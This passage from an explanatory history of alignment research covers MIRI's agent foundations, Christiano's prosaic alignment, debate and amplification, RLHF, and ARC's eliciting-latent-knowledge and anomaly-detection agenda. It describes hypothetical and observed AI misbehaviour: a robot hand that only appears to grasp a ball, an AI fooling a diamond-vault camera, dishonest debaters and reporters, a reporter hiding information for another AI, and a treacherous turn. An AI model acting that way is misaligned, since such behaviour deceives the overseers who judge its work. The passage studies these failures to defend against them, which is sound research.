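In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research alongside agent foundations, citing "recent changes to our overall picture of the strategic landscape" (MIRI, 2017). According to Soares, one theme was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their errors. MIRI wanted a method that would be understandable and easier to align from the outset. Its staff built software to test their ideas, largely in the programming language Haskell, so MIRI could now use engineers as well as unusual mathematicians.

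MIRI also decided to keep most new results internal by default. Soares worried that an insight into how to direct an AI's optimisation might help other people build more powerful AI. He also said that researchers thought more freely when they knew nobody would share their ideas. He expected substantial drawbacks, including less outside feedback and more difficulty recruiting staff and persuading donors. He had found a solution to the original version of the tiling problem but had not yet published it, and said the paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

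The policy made the programme very hard for outsiders to judge. Soares acknowledged that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract argument, with little support from working demonstrations. But he wrote in November 2018 that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

Two years later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported "less concrete progress than we expected" and said MIRI was scaling the work back. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. They lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly for a field "working under a deadline". Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the research.

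A shortage of money doesn't explain the decision. MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year and chose not to hold a fundraiser while its plans were unsettled.

The December 2020 announcement concerned the programme begun in 2017, not agent foundations, where MIRI still seemed to think it had ideas to pursue. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of foundational theory as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a model of agency that doesn't take the boundary between agent and world for granted. The other was Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism", a framework for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true world. Demski said that one of his own results was a small technical point but showed "a shift in perspective" that he considered quite important.

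### Policy before research

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and supported agent foundations on a smaller scale. The strategy it published in January 2024 had three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, public communication, and research. MIRI expected the first two to take priority over research. It had gained hope for an agreement because the public and policymakers had been more receptive to its warnings than it expected. According to a footnote, one dissenter thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support regulation.

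The agent foundations team left that June. MIRI reported at the end of 2024 that it had just over two years of reserves, so money was again not the obvious cause. It said alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". This judgement covered nearly all technical alignment work, including the kinds that had become more popular than agent foundations.

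### Did prosaic alignment displace it?

Prosaic alignment grew while agent foundations shrank, and it had some support within MIRI. Christiano argued for it in 2016, and Evan Hubinger, then a MIRI researcher, spent much of 2020 comparing 11 proposals, most of them in that tradition. But MIRI's leaders did not switch to it. When they gave up on the 2017 programme, MIRI said it remained "quite pessimistic" about most other proposals and that its next directions would probably not resemble those popular elsewhere. It then moved into policy. Displacement may describe newcomers who chose prosaic alignment as their first topic, but it does not explain well why MIRI stopped. Counts of published papers are also an unreliable measure of MIRI's work, because it kept so many results private.

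The agenda's results were mixed. Researchers made real progress on logical uncertainty and on tiling, and no result showed that the overall aim was impossible. MIRI knew about the Löbian obstacle from the start, so it can't explain a loss of confidence ten years later. But the list of open problems was still long in 2018, and none of the solutions had produced a design for a safe AI. The failure of the 2017 programme also counts somewhat against agent foundations, because Soares had described the two as closely connected.

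Evidence that deep learning would scale did not contradict MIRI's 2013 position, since Muehlhauser already expected machine learning to produce AGI first. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, has said that the choice between deep learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules, was never a crux for the institute. That is a fair point about whether MIRI considered AI dangerous, but less convincing about which research was worth doing, because a new foundation for AI is worth much less if nobody will have time to build on it. Soares wrote in 2018 that if deep learning was already close to AGI, most of the value of MIRI's work would have to come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems.

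MIRI cited lack of time as a reason in 2020 and again in 2024. Most of its researchers gave AGI forecasts in an autumn 2023 poll, and the median was nine years. Yet the 2014 agenda had claimed that solutions would be useful even if smarter-than-human AI was only ten years away. A short deadline alone was therefore not enough to make the work pointless. MIRI's decade of experience with how slowly solutions came also mattered.

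The timing supports this reading. MIRI's first retreat came almost two years before ChatGPT, so the chatbots cannot have caused it, though they may have reinforced the later decision. Both retreats depended heavily on the judgement of Yudkowsky and Soares, so they are better evidence of what two well-informed people thought than of what many researchers concluded independently.

### Work since 2024 and the case for reviving it

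Some researchers are still working on tiling. *Seeking Collaborators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, invited others to join a tiling agents agenda. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes that builds on work from 2025, drops the assumption that an agent knows exactly what its future self will choose. The notes contain a proof that an error in this knowledge adds to the error in the final result but doesn't multiply. For the agent to trust its successor, the error must also shrink to zero as the agent learns. These projects are little evidence of a wider recovery.

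The original argument for the agenda still has force, because testing can't show that a system much more capable than its testers is safe. A newer argument comes from outside the field. Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues that progress in software verification and large language models has made it worth returning to programs that inspect and modify themselves. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, she proposes that every such modification carry a proof, so that people could establish properties of the whole system even as it changes. She doesn't present this as agent foundations, but it addresses a similar problem.

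Her proposal may also avoid part of the Löbian obstacle. If a fixed checker examines a separate proof for each change, the system doesn't need to prove that all its future reasoning will be sound. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* similarly preferred research that keeps one level of the system fixed, since this might make useful guarantees easier to obtain. But the checker can only enforce properties that people have managed to specify, and the obstacle returns if the system tries to replace the checker with one that reasons just as powerfully.

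## The turn to prosaic alignment, 2016 to 2021

While MIRI was losing confidence in its research, much of the rest of the field moved to prosaic alignment. Christiano made the main public case for it in November 2016, when deep learning's best-known successes were in recognising images and playing games.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano started from the possibility of "prosaic" AGI, which people would build without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought the chance of this was more than 10%. He imagined a large neural network that reproduced the quick, intuitive part of human thought. Developers would add memory and attention, then train the whole system by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

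Nobody knew how to align a system like that. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate, such as profit. Christiano imagined an AI-run organisation trained to maximise profits. A weak one would make money for its shareholders, but a very powerful one might manipulate governments, and its owners might be unable to stop it. Developers could agree to use only restricted systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

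Christiano expected that if AGI were built with known methods, having the finished system might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but it wouldn't take them from having no idea to having a solution. They could therefore start work immediately. Even if the right solution depended entirely on which design developers chose, researchers could bet on the most likely one. If that design had a 25% chance of being chosen, knowing the choice in advance would make their work at most four times faster.

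He also argued that prosaic AGI was more likely if powerful AI came soon, when alignment work would matter most. He guessed that an hour of work was perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years. Even if the chance of that were only 20%, the early case would have a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0.8 for the later one, so it should get about 70% of the attention.

Researchers could also test their ideas on real learning systems, although in 2016 this was mostly a hope. Christiano admitted that the existing alignment proposals were too vague for anyone to implement them, or even to know which experiments to run.

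He answered three objections:

- *It is too early to do useful work.* Christiano replied that researchers might already know roughly what AGI would look like. If they couldn't do anything useful with that knowledge now, they would be in trouble when it arrived.
- *Prosaic AGI is impossible to align.* Some MIRI researchers thought that people first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because one must rule out every possible approach. If the problem really was hopeless, strong evidence of that would help persuade developers to change course or coordinate.
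- *Alignment may turn out to be easy.* In that case, researchers should be able to solve it quickly and move on.

Even a reader who thought prosaic AGI unlikely could accept this argument for pursuing prosaic alignment. But it also made the agenda hard to abandon. Because both success and a convincing failure would be valuable, Christiano's case gave researchers little idea of what result should make them stop.

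### Problems that researchers could work on

Five months earlier, Christiano, Amodei, Steinhardt and three co-authors had published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They described accidents a cleaning robot might cause. It might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or switch off its camera so it saw no mess. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or use habits learned in an office on a dangerous factory floor. The fifth problem was scalable oversight, which here meant training the robot well when people had time to check only a little of its work.

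The two documents made different cases for similar work. A machine-learning researcher could study the robot's problems without believing in AGI, whereas Christiano's post explained why someone worried about AGI should study ordinary machine learning. MIRI was also interested in machine-learning systems. Taylor et al. (2016) explored eight research areas for aligning advanced machine learning, but they considered a solution unsatisfactory if it would fail on much more capable systems.

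### Three ways to supervise a stronger system

In 2018 researchers published three related proposals for scalable oversight, which were meant to help people supervise AI on tasks they couldn't judge unaided. Christiano developed iterated amplification, Geoffrey Irving led work on debate at OpenAI, and Jan Leike led work on recursive reward modelling at DeepMind.

Suppose a model summarises a 300-page novel, and the person checking the summary has no time to read the book. In iterated amplification, the person breaks up the task:

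1. Divide the novel into 30 passages of ten pages, and have the model summarise each one. A person can check any of these summaries in a few minutes.
2. Combine the 30 summaries into three longer sections of the story, and check each section against the ten summaries it came from.
3. Combine the three sections into a summary of the novel, and check it against them.
4. Train a new model to produce the final summary directly, then use that model as an assistant on a harder task.

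There are 34 small jobs, and none requires reading more than ten pages. But a detail in chapter 2 may matter only because of something in chapter 20, and every person could approve their own part while the final summary missed the point. Yudkowsky similarly criticized the general method for hiding the hard part of the problem in the way the pieces interacted.

OpenAI researchers, including Christiano, tried a version of this on whole books in 2021. The model produced sensible summaries, but these matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of the books.

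In a debate, one model would defend the summary and another would attack it. To show that the summary left out a murder, the critic could point to the page where it happens, and the judge would need to read only that page. Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. A program given six pixels of an image identified the digit 59% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, accuracy rose to 89%. This was encouraging, but identifying a digit is much simpler than judging a dispute about a novel or a scientific theory.

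Recursive reward modelling would first train assistants to help evaluate the main model's work. If the model wrote a summary, one assistant might check the plot and another the treatment of the characters. With their help, a person could judge the whole summary, and those judgements would be the reward for training the main model. The assistants would also need supervision, but their tasks should be easier.

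### Obfuscated arguments

In December 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem with debate that they called "obfuscated arguments". A dishonest debater can give a long argument that contains a mistake nobody can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to show the judge where the mistake is.

For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two primes that neither debater can find. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but has to guess which. If only one is false, the guess has a one in ten chance of being right, and the dishonest debater can then divide that range into ten more. After three rounds,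 the honest debater's chance of having guessed right every time is one in a thousand.

Here the honest debater could explain the quick test to the judge instead. A messier question may have no such shortcut. The judge also cannot simply accept the complaint that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, correct argument.

The finding weakened the case for debate as it was then designed, but it didn't end the agenda. Irving and others published new versions meant to address the problem in 2023 and 2025. In 2023 Christiano still considered debate a plausible way to align mildly superhuman systems. He had left OpenAI to return to theory at the start of 2021, soon after the finding, but the timing alone doesn't show that the finding led him to leave. By then, much of the practical effort had gone into a simpler method.

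### How RLHF took over

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and said which they preferred. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a score, *r*:

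probability of preferring A to B = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's actual choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to earn high scores, so people don't need to judge every movement. About 900 judgements were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been hard to specify in code.

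RLHF rewards whatever looks good to the people judging, which is why its creators wanted something better. In another experiment, a robot hand meant to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he intended RLHF as a first step. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that human judgements would be too expensive to train AI on, so they had little interest in what would go wrong later. He considered using artificial feedback for the 2017 experiment, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing, and the result answered the researchers' objection about cost.

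The later steps took longer. Christiano hoped to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year, but he now says both estimates were about 2.5 times too optimistic. Irving's team completed the first language-model project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which improved the method until it seemed ready to use in products, and some members then began applying it there.

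Unlike the more ambitious proposals, RLHF worked on existing models and companies could use it. By the end of 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all used it to train assistants.

### What people could have known, and when

The timing of the main results makes it possible to rule out some explanations for the turn.

| Year | Results in deep learning | Alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players | "Concrete Problems"; Christiano's case for prosaic alignment |
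| 2017 | The transformer, the design behind modern language models; AlphaGo Zero learns Go without human games | RLHF on Atari games and simulated robots |
| 2018 | GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model | Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling |
| 2019 | GPT-2 writes fairly fluent paragraphs | First RLHF results from Irving's language-model team |
| 2020 | Scaling laws show that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power; GPT-3 | RLHF for summaries; obfuscated arguments |
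| 2021 | Codex writes working computer programs | Book summaries; WebGPT, a model trained to answer questions by browsing the web |

All three oversight proposals were published before GPT-2, so the success of large language models cannot explain why researchers started working on them. They were betting on what deep learning would become, and few of their colleagues shared the bet. Leike told DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that AGI might be about six years away, and according to Richard Ngo, who was on the team, almost nobody else at DeepMind agreed except Shane Legg, one of its founders.

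GPT-3 gave everyone stronger evidence in 2020 that known methods could go a long way, so people who joined after that may have been responding to the same evidence. It made prosaic AGI seem more likely, but it didn't show that amplification or debate would align it. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says that most follow-up work to RLHF didn't work very well with GPT-3, which he considers the most compelling argument that his early work on RLHF had little impact.

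New jobs and funding also arrived around the same time as the argument. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, and Open Philanthropy was becoming active in the field. In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano told applicants for one source of funding that he wanted work that advanced alignment more than it advanced AI in general. He also warned that he would naturally favour topics he considered important. People who shared his views could therefore have found it easier to get support, whether or not his argument had persuaded them.

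### Ngo's criticism

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021, agrees in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that Christiano's prediction has held up, because AGI is much closer and researchers have learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence on the way. He objects to what people did with the prediction.

Ngo argues that the engineering soon lost its connection to the theory. Christiano's case for amplification relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, but the language-model papers added RLHF because it improved performance. Ngo thinks a farsighted researcher interested only in more powerful AI would have done little differently in those papers. RLHF was supposed to lead to better oversight, but "this next thing never came". He knows of only two attempts at more principled oversight research at OpenAI, and neither made much progress.

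The justifications also came to involve more steps. Christiano worked on RLHF to prepare for scalable oversight. Amodei then scaled up language models partly so that alignment researchers would have better ones to study. Each step might have been reasonable, but together they allowed people to describe almost any improvement in AI as alignment research. Christiano opposed the scaling strategy internally, as Ngo understands it, but didn't criticise OpenAI in public. Ngo thinks people then treated Christiano's good predictions as evidence for OpenAI's strategy as a whole, which would be herding.

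Ngo also blames prestige and the fear of criticising powerful people. He says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he once strongly downvoted a post because he feared it would alienate the company. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* accuses the field of giving up clear thinking about AGI for "conformity to the ML ontology", the usual way machine-learning researchers see their subject.

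Much of this rests on Ngo's memory and on what he infers about other people's motives. He also prefers a rival agenda, agent foundations, which he now works on. His admission about his own choices is stronger evidence than his guesses about Christiano's. Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague, gave him some support in the replies. Kulveit's group had ideas in early 2023 for making language models more capable but decided not to publish them. It got almost no credit for this, he said, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Its funding has since improved.

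### The defence of RLHF

Christiano still defends his work on RLHF. He argues that researchers need to build the basic solution before they can study where it fails, and that debate and recursive reward modelling use the same components. He also guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI closer by only a few days.

Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's effect was like adding about $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable. Christiano replied that OpenAI could have achieved a similar effect by training the model on examples of good conversations, and that someone would have developed RLHF anyway.

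Ngo finds this hard to believe. He points to a 2022 OpenAI result in which people preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to those from a model more than 100 times larger. Barnes objected that the smaller model had been trained to please the people judging it. Ngo first said this didn't change his point much, but later conceded that it might shrink the effect considerably.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave a scientific reason for starting with RLHF. If debate seemed to work, researchers would need an RLHF baseline to tell whether the arguments had helped or the model had simply benefited from human feedback. Marks has an interest in defending this kind of work, but his reasoning holds regardless. It justifies starting with RLHF, though it doesn't explain why the later steps received so much less effort.

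Other replies complicated Ngo's account of people's motives. One commenter noted that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small theoretical organisation, which seems an odd choice for people seeking influence. Ngo answered that the benefits of working at a leading company diminish after a few years. Another commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had praised OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries for measuring how badly things went when a model was optimised too hard for high scores. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking the work had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

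Christiano is mostly proud of his 2016 post, but he now thinks it put too much weight on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding. Ngo similarly criticizes the post for treating a deeper understanding of intelligence as an alternative to prosaic alignment, when researchers could use that understanding to align systems built by ordinary deep learning. Christiano now believes the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding, with a little effort going to the most promising new methods.

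## Eliciting latent knowledge, 2021 to 2026

By the time he founded ARC, Christiano had come to think that the most severe difficulties with debate and amplification would remain even if both methods worked perfectly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the problem that became ARC's focus. A model may represent a fact that people badly want to know but can't check, and nobody knows how to train the model to report it.

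### The diamond in the vault

In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its *predictor* takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The AI then searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A sequence that puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera would look just as good as one that stops a thief.

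The predictor must represent the trick in some form, or it couldn't predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and have to hope that it answers honestly in the others.

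Training might produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

Suppose the developers have 1,000 training cases, all of which people judged correctly. Both reporters score 1,000, so the developers cannot use the scores to pick out the translator, and more cases of the same kind would not help. In a later case where the thief fools the camera completely, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people had misjudged ten of the training cases, the simulator would copy their mistakes and still score 1,000, while the translator would score 990, so choosing by score would mean choosing the wrong reporter.

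### Builder and breaker

ARC worked on the problem on paper, as a game between two roles. The "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter. The "breaker" then describes a possible world in which that training would produce a dishonest one. One round went like this:

1. The builder suggests that a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people. The operator then labels the cases, because the operator knows what really happened.
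2. This defeats the simple human simulator. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer, and the translator gives the right one.
3. The breaker imagines a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter matches the labels as well as the translator does.
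4. A much more capable AI might later exploit a fact about transistors that no person knows. The translator would report the tampering and the thorough simulator would miss it, so the breaker wins.

In the next round, the builder gave people AI assistants. The breaker granted that debate or amplification would keep the assistants honest, but objected that training them to explain a discovery to people might take far more computing power than training a predictor that only uses it. The builder then let people replace their whole picture of the world with whichever one predicted best. The breaker answered that the best picture might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond. Much of ARC's research concentrated on "ontology identification", its term for matching a machine's concepts to a person's.

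ARC rejected a proposal if there was a single coherent counterexample, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues wanted methods that would keep working however capable models became, because a method that works at human level might fail soon afterwards and leave no time to invent another. One reader, who later entered ARC's contest, found this standard strange and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduced the risk. The objection matters for interpreting the results, because a proposal that ARC rejected might still work on the systems people build.

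In the report, ARC also expressed optimism that by the end of 2022 it would either be much closer to solving the problem or understand much better what made it difficult.

### The prize

In January 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* opened the problem to outsiders, offering between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy. A strategy qualified if it handled every counterexample ARC had published so far, even if a new one could defeat it. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board and entered the contest, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that it was mostly meant to find people ARC might hire.

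In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Karnofsky's entries would have earned $15,000 if board members had been eligible. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest received 197 proposals in all and awarded $274,000, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

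Sam Marks, who had received the largest award of the first round, proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a film of the untouched room. Raising the screen takes one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of video. A translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened. A human simulator says the diamond is missing on each of the first nine attempts but safe on the tenth.

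A small change is hard to define. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but reverses its meaning, so for this predictor an honest translator would be the reporter whose answers change abruptly. ARC also found counterexamples to the other winning ideas.

| Winning idea | How it could still fail |
|---|---|
| Reward the reporter when its answers help another AI | It could hide information for the other AI in details people can't check, such as events on the dark side of the Moon |
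| Penalise the reporter for using many parts of the predictor | Working out what a person will believe may take fewer parts than working out the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The most efficient compression might simulate a person and discard everything else |
| Alter the predictor until one answer changes, then check that the other answers still make sense | The reporter could detect the alteration and give the answers a person would expect |
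| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may acquire a new way of modelling the world, for which a human simulator is easier to add |

ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries, but it had already considered most of the approaches and had underestimated how much the entrants would converge. The contestant who disliked the worst-case standard later described people in Berkeley that winter sharing training strategies over lunch and going on weekend retreats devoted to ELK. The contestant guessed that at least 100 people, and quite plausibly more than 500, had engaged with the problem, and thought ELK had taught newcomers a common language. But the contestant also sympathised with the argument that ELK had reduced independent thinking about alignment.

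The convergence fits that argument. The entrants started from the same report, examples and list of broken ideas, so their 197 proposals were far from independent. They may also have converged because there are few obvious things to try.

### Experiments on language models

The first well-known experiment came from outside ARC. In December 2022, Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues published "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision". They wanted to find out what a model represents as true without using labelled answers.

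Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, then gives each version a probability of being true. Burns and colleagues first removed the average difference between the two kinds of ending, so that the probe could not just read the last word. They then trained it to minimise:

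[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises the probe for answering 50% to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 to both has 1.45.

CCS averaged about 71% accuracy across six models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67% for the models' own answers. When Burns and colleagues gave one model a misleading prompt, its own answers became up to 9.5 percentage points less accurate, but the accuracy of CCS on that model did not fall. This looked like a small, working example of extracting the truth from a model that outputs something else.

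A year later a team at Google DeepMind challenged that interpretation in "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023). They proved that a probe can minimise the loss by tracking any property of a question, such as whether it is longer than 20 words, instead of truth. The probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every long question, and do the reverse for short ones. Its loss would be zero even though it had learned nothing about the answers.

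The proof shows only that a useless probe can exist, so the team also tested what CCS found in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of each film review, the probe often learned to tell which word they had added. When they included the opinion of a fictional character called Alice, it tended to learn her opinion of the film instead of whether the review was favourable. This second probe was an example of the human simulator in a real language model. The team concluded that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. One of the team, Vikrant Varma, had shared a prize in ARC's contest.

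Probes did better when researchers had some right answers to train them on. In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models", Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes in contexts where the model answered truthfully, then tested them on prompts containing "Bob". They scored each probe by how often it rated a true answer above a false one. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap in scores between the model's truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions. For example, if the model's own answers scored 0.95 without "Bob" and 0.45 with it, recovering 89% of the gap would mean a probe score of about 0.9.

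This is encouraging for building a translator, since the correct answer could still be read from the model when it gave the wrong one. But the researchers had introduced the mistakes themselves, and people already knew the answers to the questions. ARC's hard case involves a fact that no person understands, where the model's concepts may not match human ones at all.

### From translation to explanation

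By the end of 2022 ARC had put almost all its effort into one of the approaches from its report. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes to learn why the diamond normally appears on camera, then check whether the same reason applies in a new case. Normally the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the video doesn't change, but that explanation no longer holds. It is possible to notice this without knowing how the theft worked. On a podcast with Filan (2023), Xu discussed the idea as a possible warning of a "treacherous turn", when an AI that had behaved well suddenly turns against people.

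The method could also raise false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, an ingenious defence against a thief would be a new reason for the diamond to appear safe, and the method might flag it just as it would flag tampering. ARC thought it might avoid this by comparing the camera with a pressure plate under the diamond, but put the idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation was.

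Mathematically proving how a large neural network behaves would be too difficult, so "Formalizing the presumption of independence" (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) looked for rules for weaker "heuristic arguments", which treat quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection. If two parts of a network are each active 10% of the time, the first estimate is that both are active 1% of the time. Pointing out that they receive the same input would change that estimate.

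By this time ARC had largely met the more modest half of its forecast. It had not solved ELK, but it had identified the difficulty as defining what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour and finding one automatically. It also advised experimenters against working on ELK directly, because existing models posed hard anomaly-detection problems but no hard instances of ELK.

### Competing with sampling

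In 2025 ARC chose a narrower goal, which Eric Neyman describes in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Suppose developers have a detector that flags catastrophic outputs, and want to know how often a model would produce one. They could run the model on random inputs and count the flagged outputs. But if a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ runs, they would need about that many runs to see one.

Now suppose they understand the model well enough to know that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. They can estimate each chance separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply:

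10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

The answer depends on the conditions being independent. If one hidden cause produced all three, the true chance could be as high as one in a million, so a mistaken explanation could be very dangerous.

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that understanding never has to do worse than sampling. If someone runs a network on *n* random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by *n*. According to the principle, a suitable explanation of the network always exists that would let an algorithm do at least as well in about the same time:

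squared error ≤ variance / *n*

The algorithm has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure and never relies on untested inputs resembling tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of the term.

In one example, a small network takes 100 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 0 or 1. According to the explanation, only the first ten inputs matter, and the outputs for their 1,024 combinations follow no further pattern. With time for 512 runs, sampling typically misses the true average by about 2.2 percentage points. In the same time, a mechanistic algorithm can check 512 different combinations and assume that half of the rest give a 1, for a typical error of about 1.1 points. With time for 1,024 runs, it would get the exact answer, while sampling would still have some error.

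For a large model, the explanation might be as big as the network and just as unreadable to people. ARC hopes to build it up during training, using about as much computation as the training does. Its clearest success so far is an algorithm that outperforms sampling on simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the explanation has to capture.

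### Objections and Christiano's return

David Matolcsi worked at ARC for a little over a year and left sceptical, for reasons he set out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). One is a problem he calls capacity allocation. An algorithm with limited computing power can't explain everything in a model, so it needs a way to select the parts worth explaining. In his post on finding explanations, he argued that ARC couldn't explain anything interesting without solving this problem, that it seemed extremely hard, and that nobody knew how to solve it.

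A colleague at ARC thought Matolcsi had described the plan and its problems well, but that the best case for the work rested on a more modest goal, a theory of heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. A later reply to Matolcsi said the plan had become much more concrete and no longer seemed to need capacity allocation.

His wider doubt still has some force. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one ARC researcher's personal account, admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure "will be a huge red flag". It also returns to an obstacle from the 2022 contest, where ARC rejected several entries because a dishonest reporter could be so scrambled that nobody could tell what it was doing. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled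 this way, which would defeat ARC's own methods too if they examined only the finished network. ARC's answer is to watch the structure form during training, before anything can hide it.

When Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, he planned to spend his first six months mainly on this agenda. He considers it undervalued, and the most promising single backup if more conventional methods fail. In *Returning to ARC*, he considers it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was. ARC's most ambitious goals depend on both being true, and he gives those goals about a 10% chance. If the agenda fails, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. That prediction is easier to check than the 2021 forecast, under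 which either a solution or a clearer view of the problem would have counted as progress.

Someone replying on ARC's behalf in the comments on Christiano's post says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. One of its test networks, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers, has only 432 parameters, whereas frontier models may have trillions. A commenter claims to have explained that network completely but keeps the code private, so outsiders can't check the claim.

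ARC has also asked the public for help again, launching the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants try to improve ARC's algorithms for networks with random weights, and they had posted 67 write-ups by 18 August 2026. The entries have measurable errors, so judging them doesn't depend on whether ARC's staff can imagine a counterexample. But the contest covers only the random networks on which ARC already does well, so its results won't show whether anyone can explain a trained network.

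### The problem, the name and the crowd

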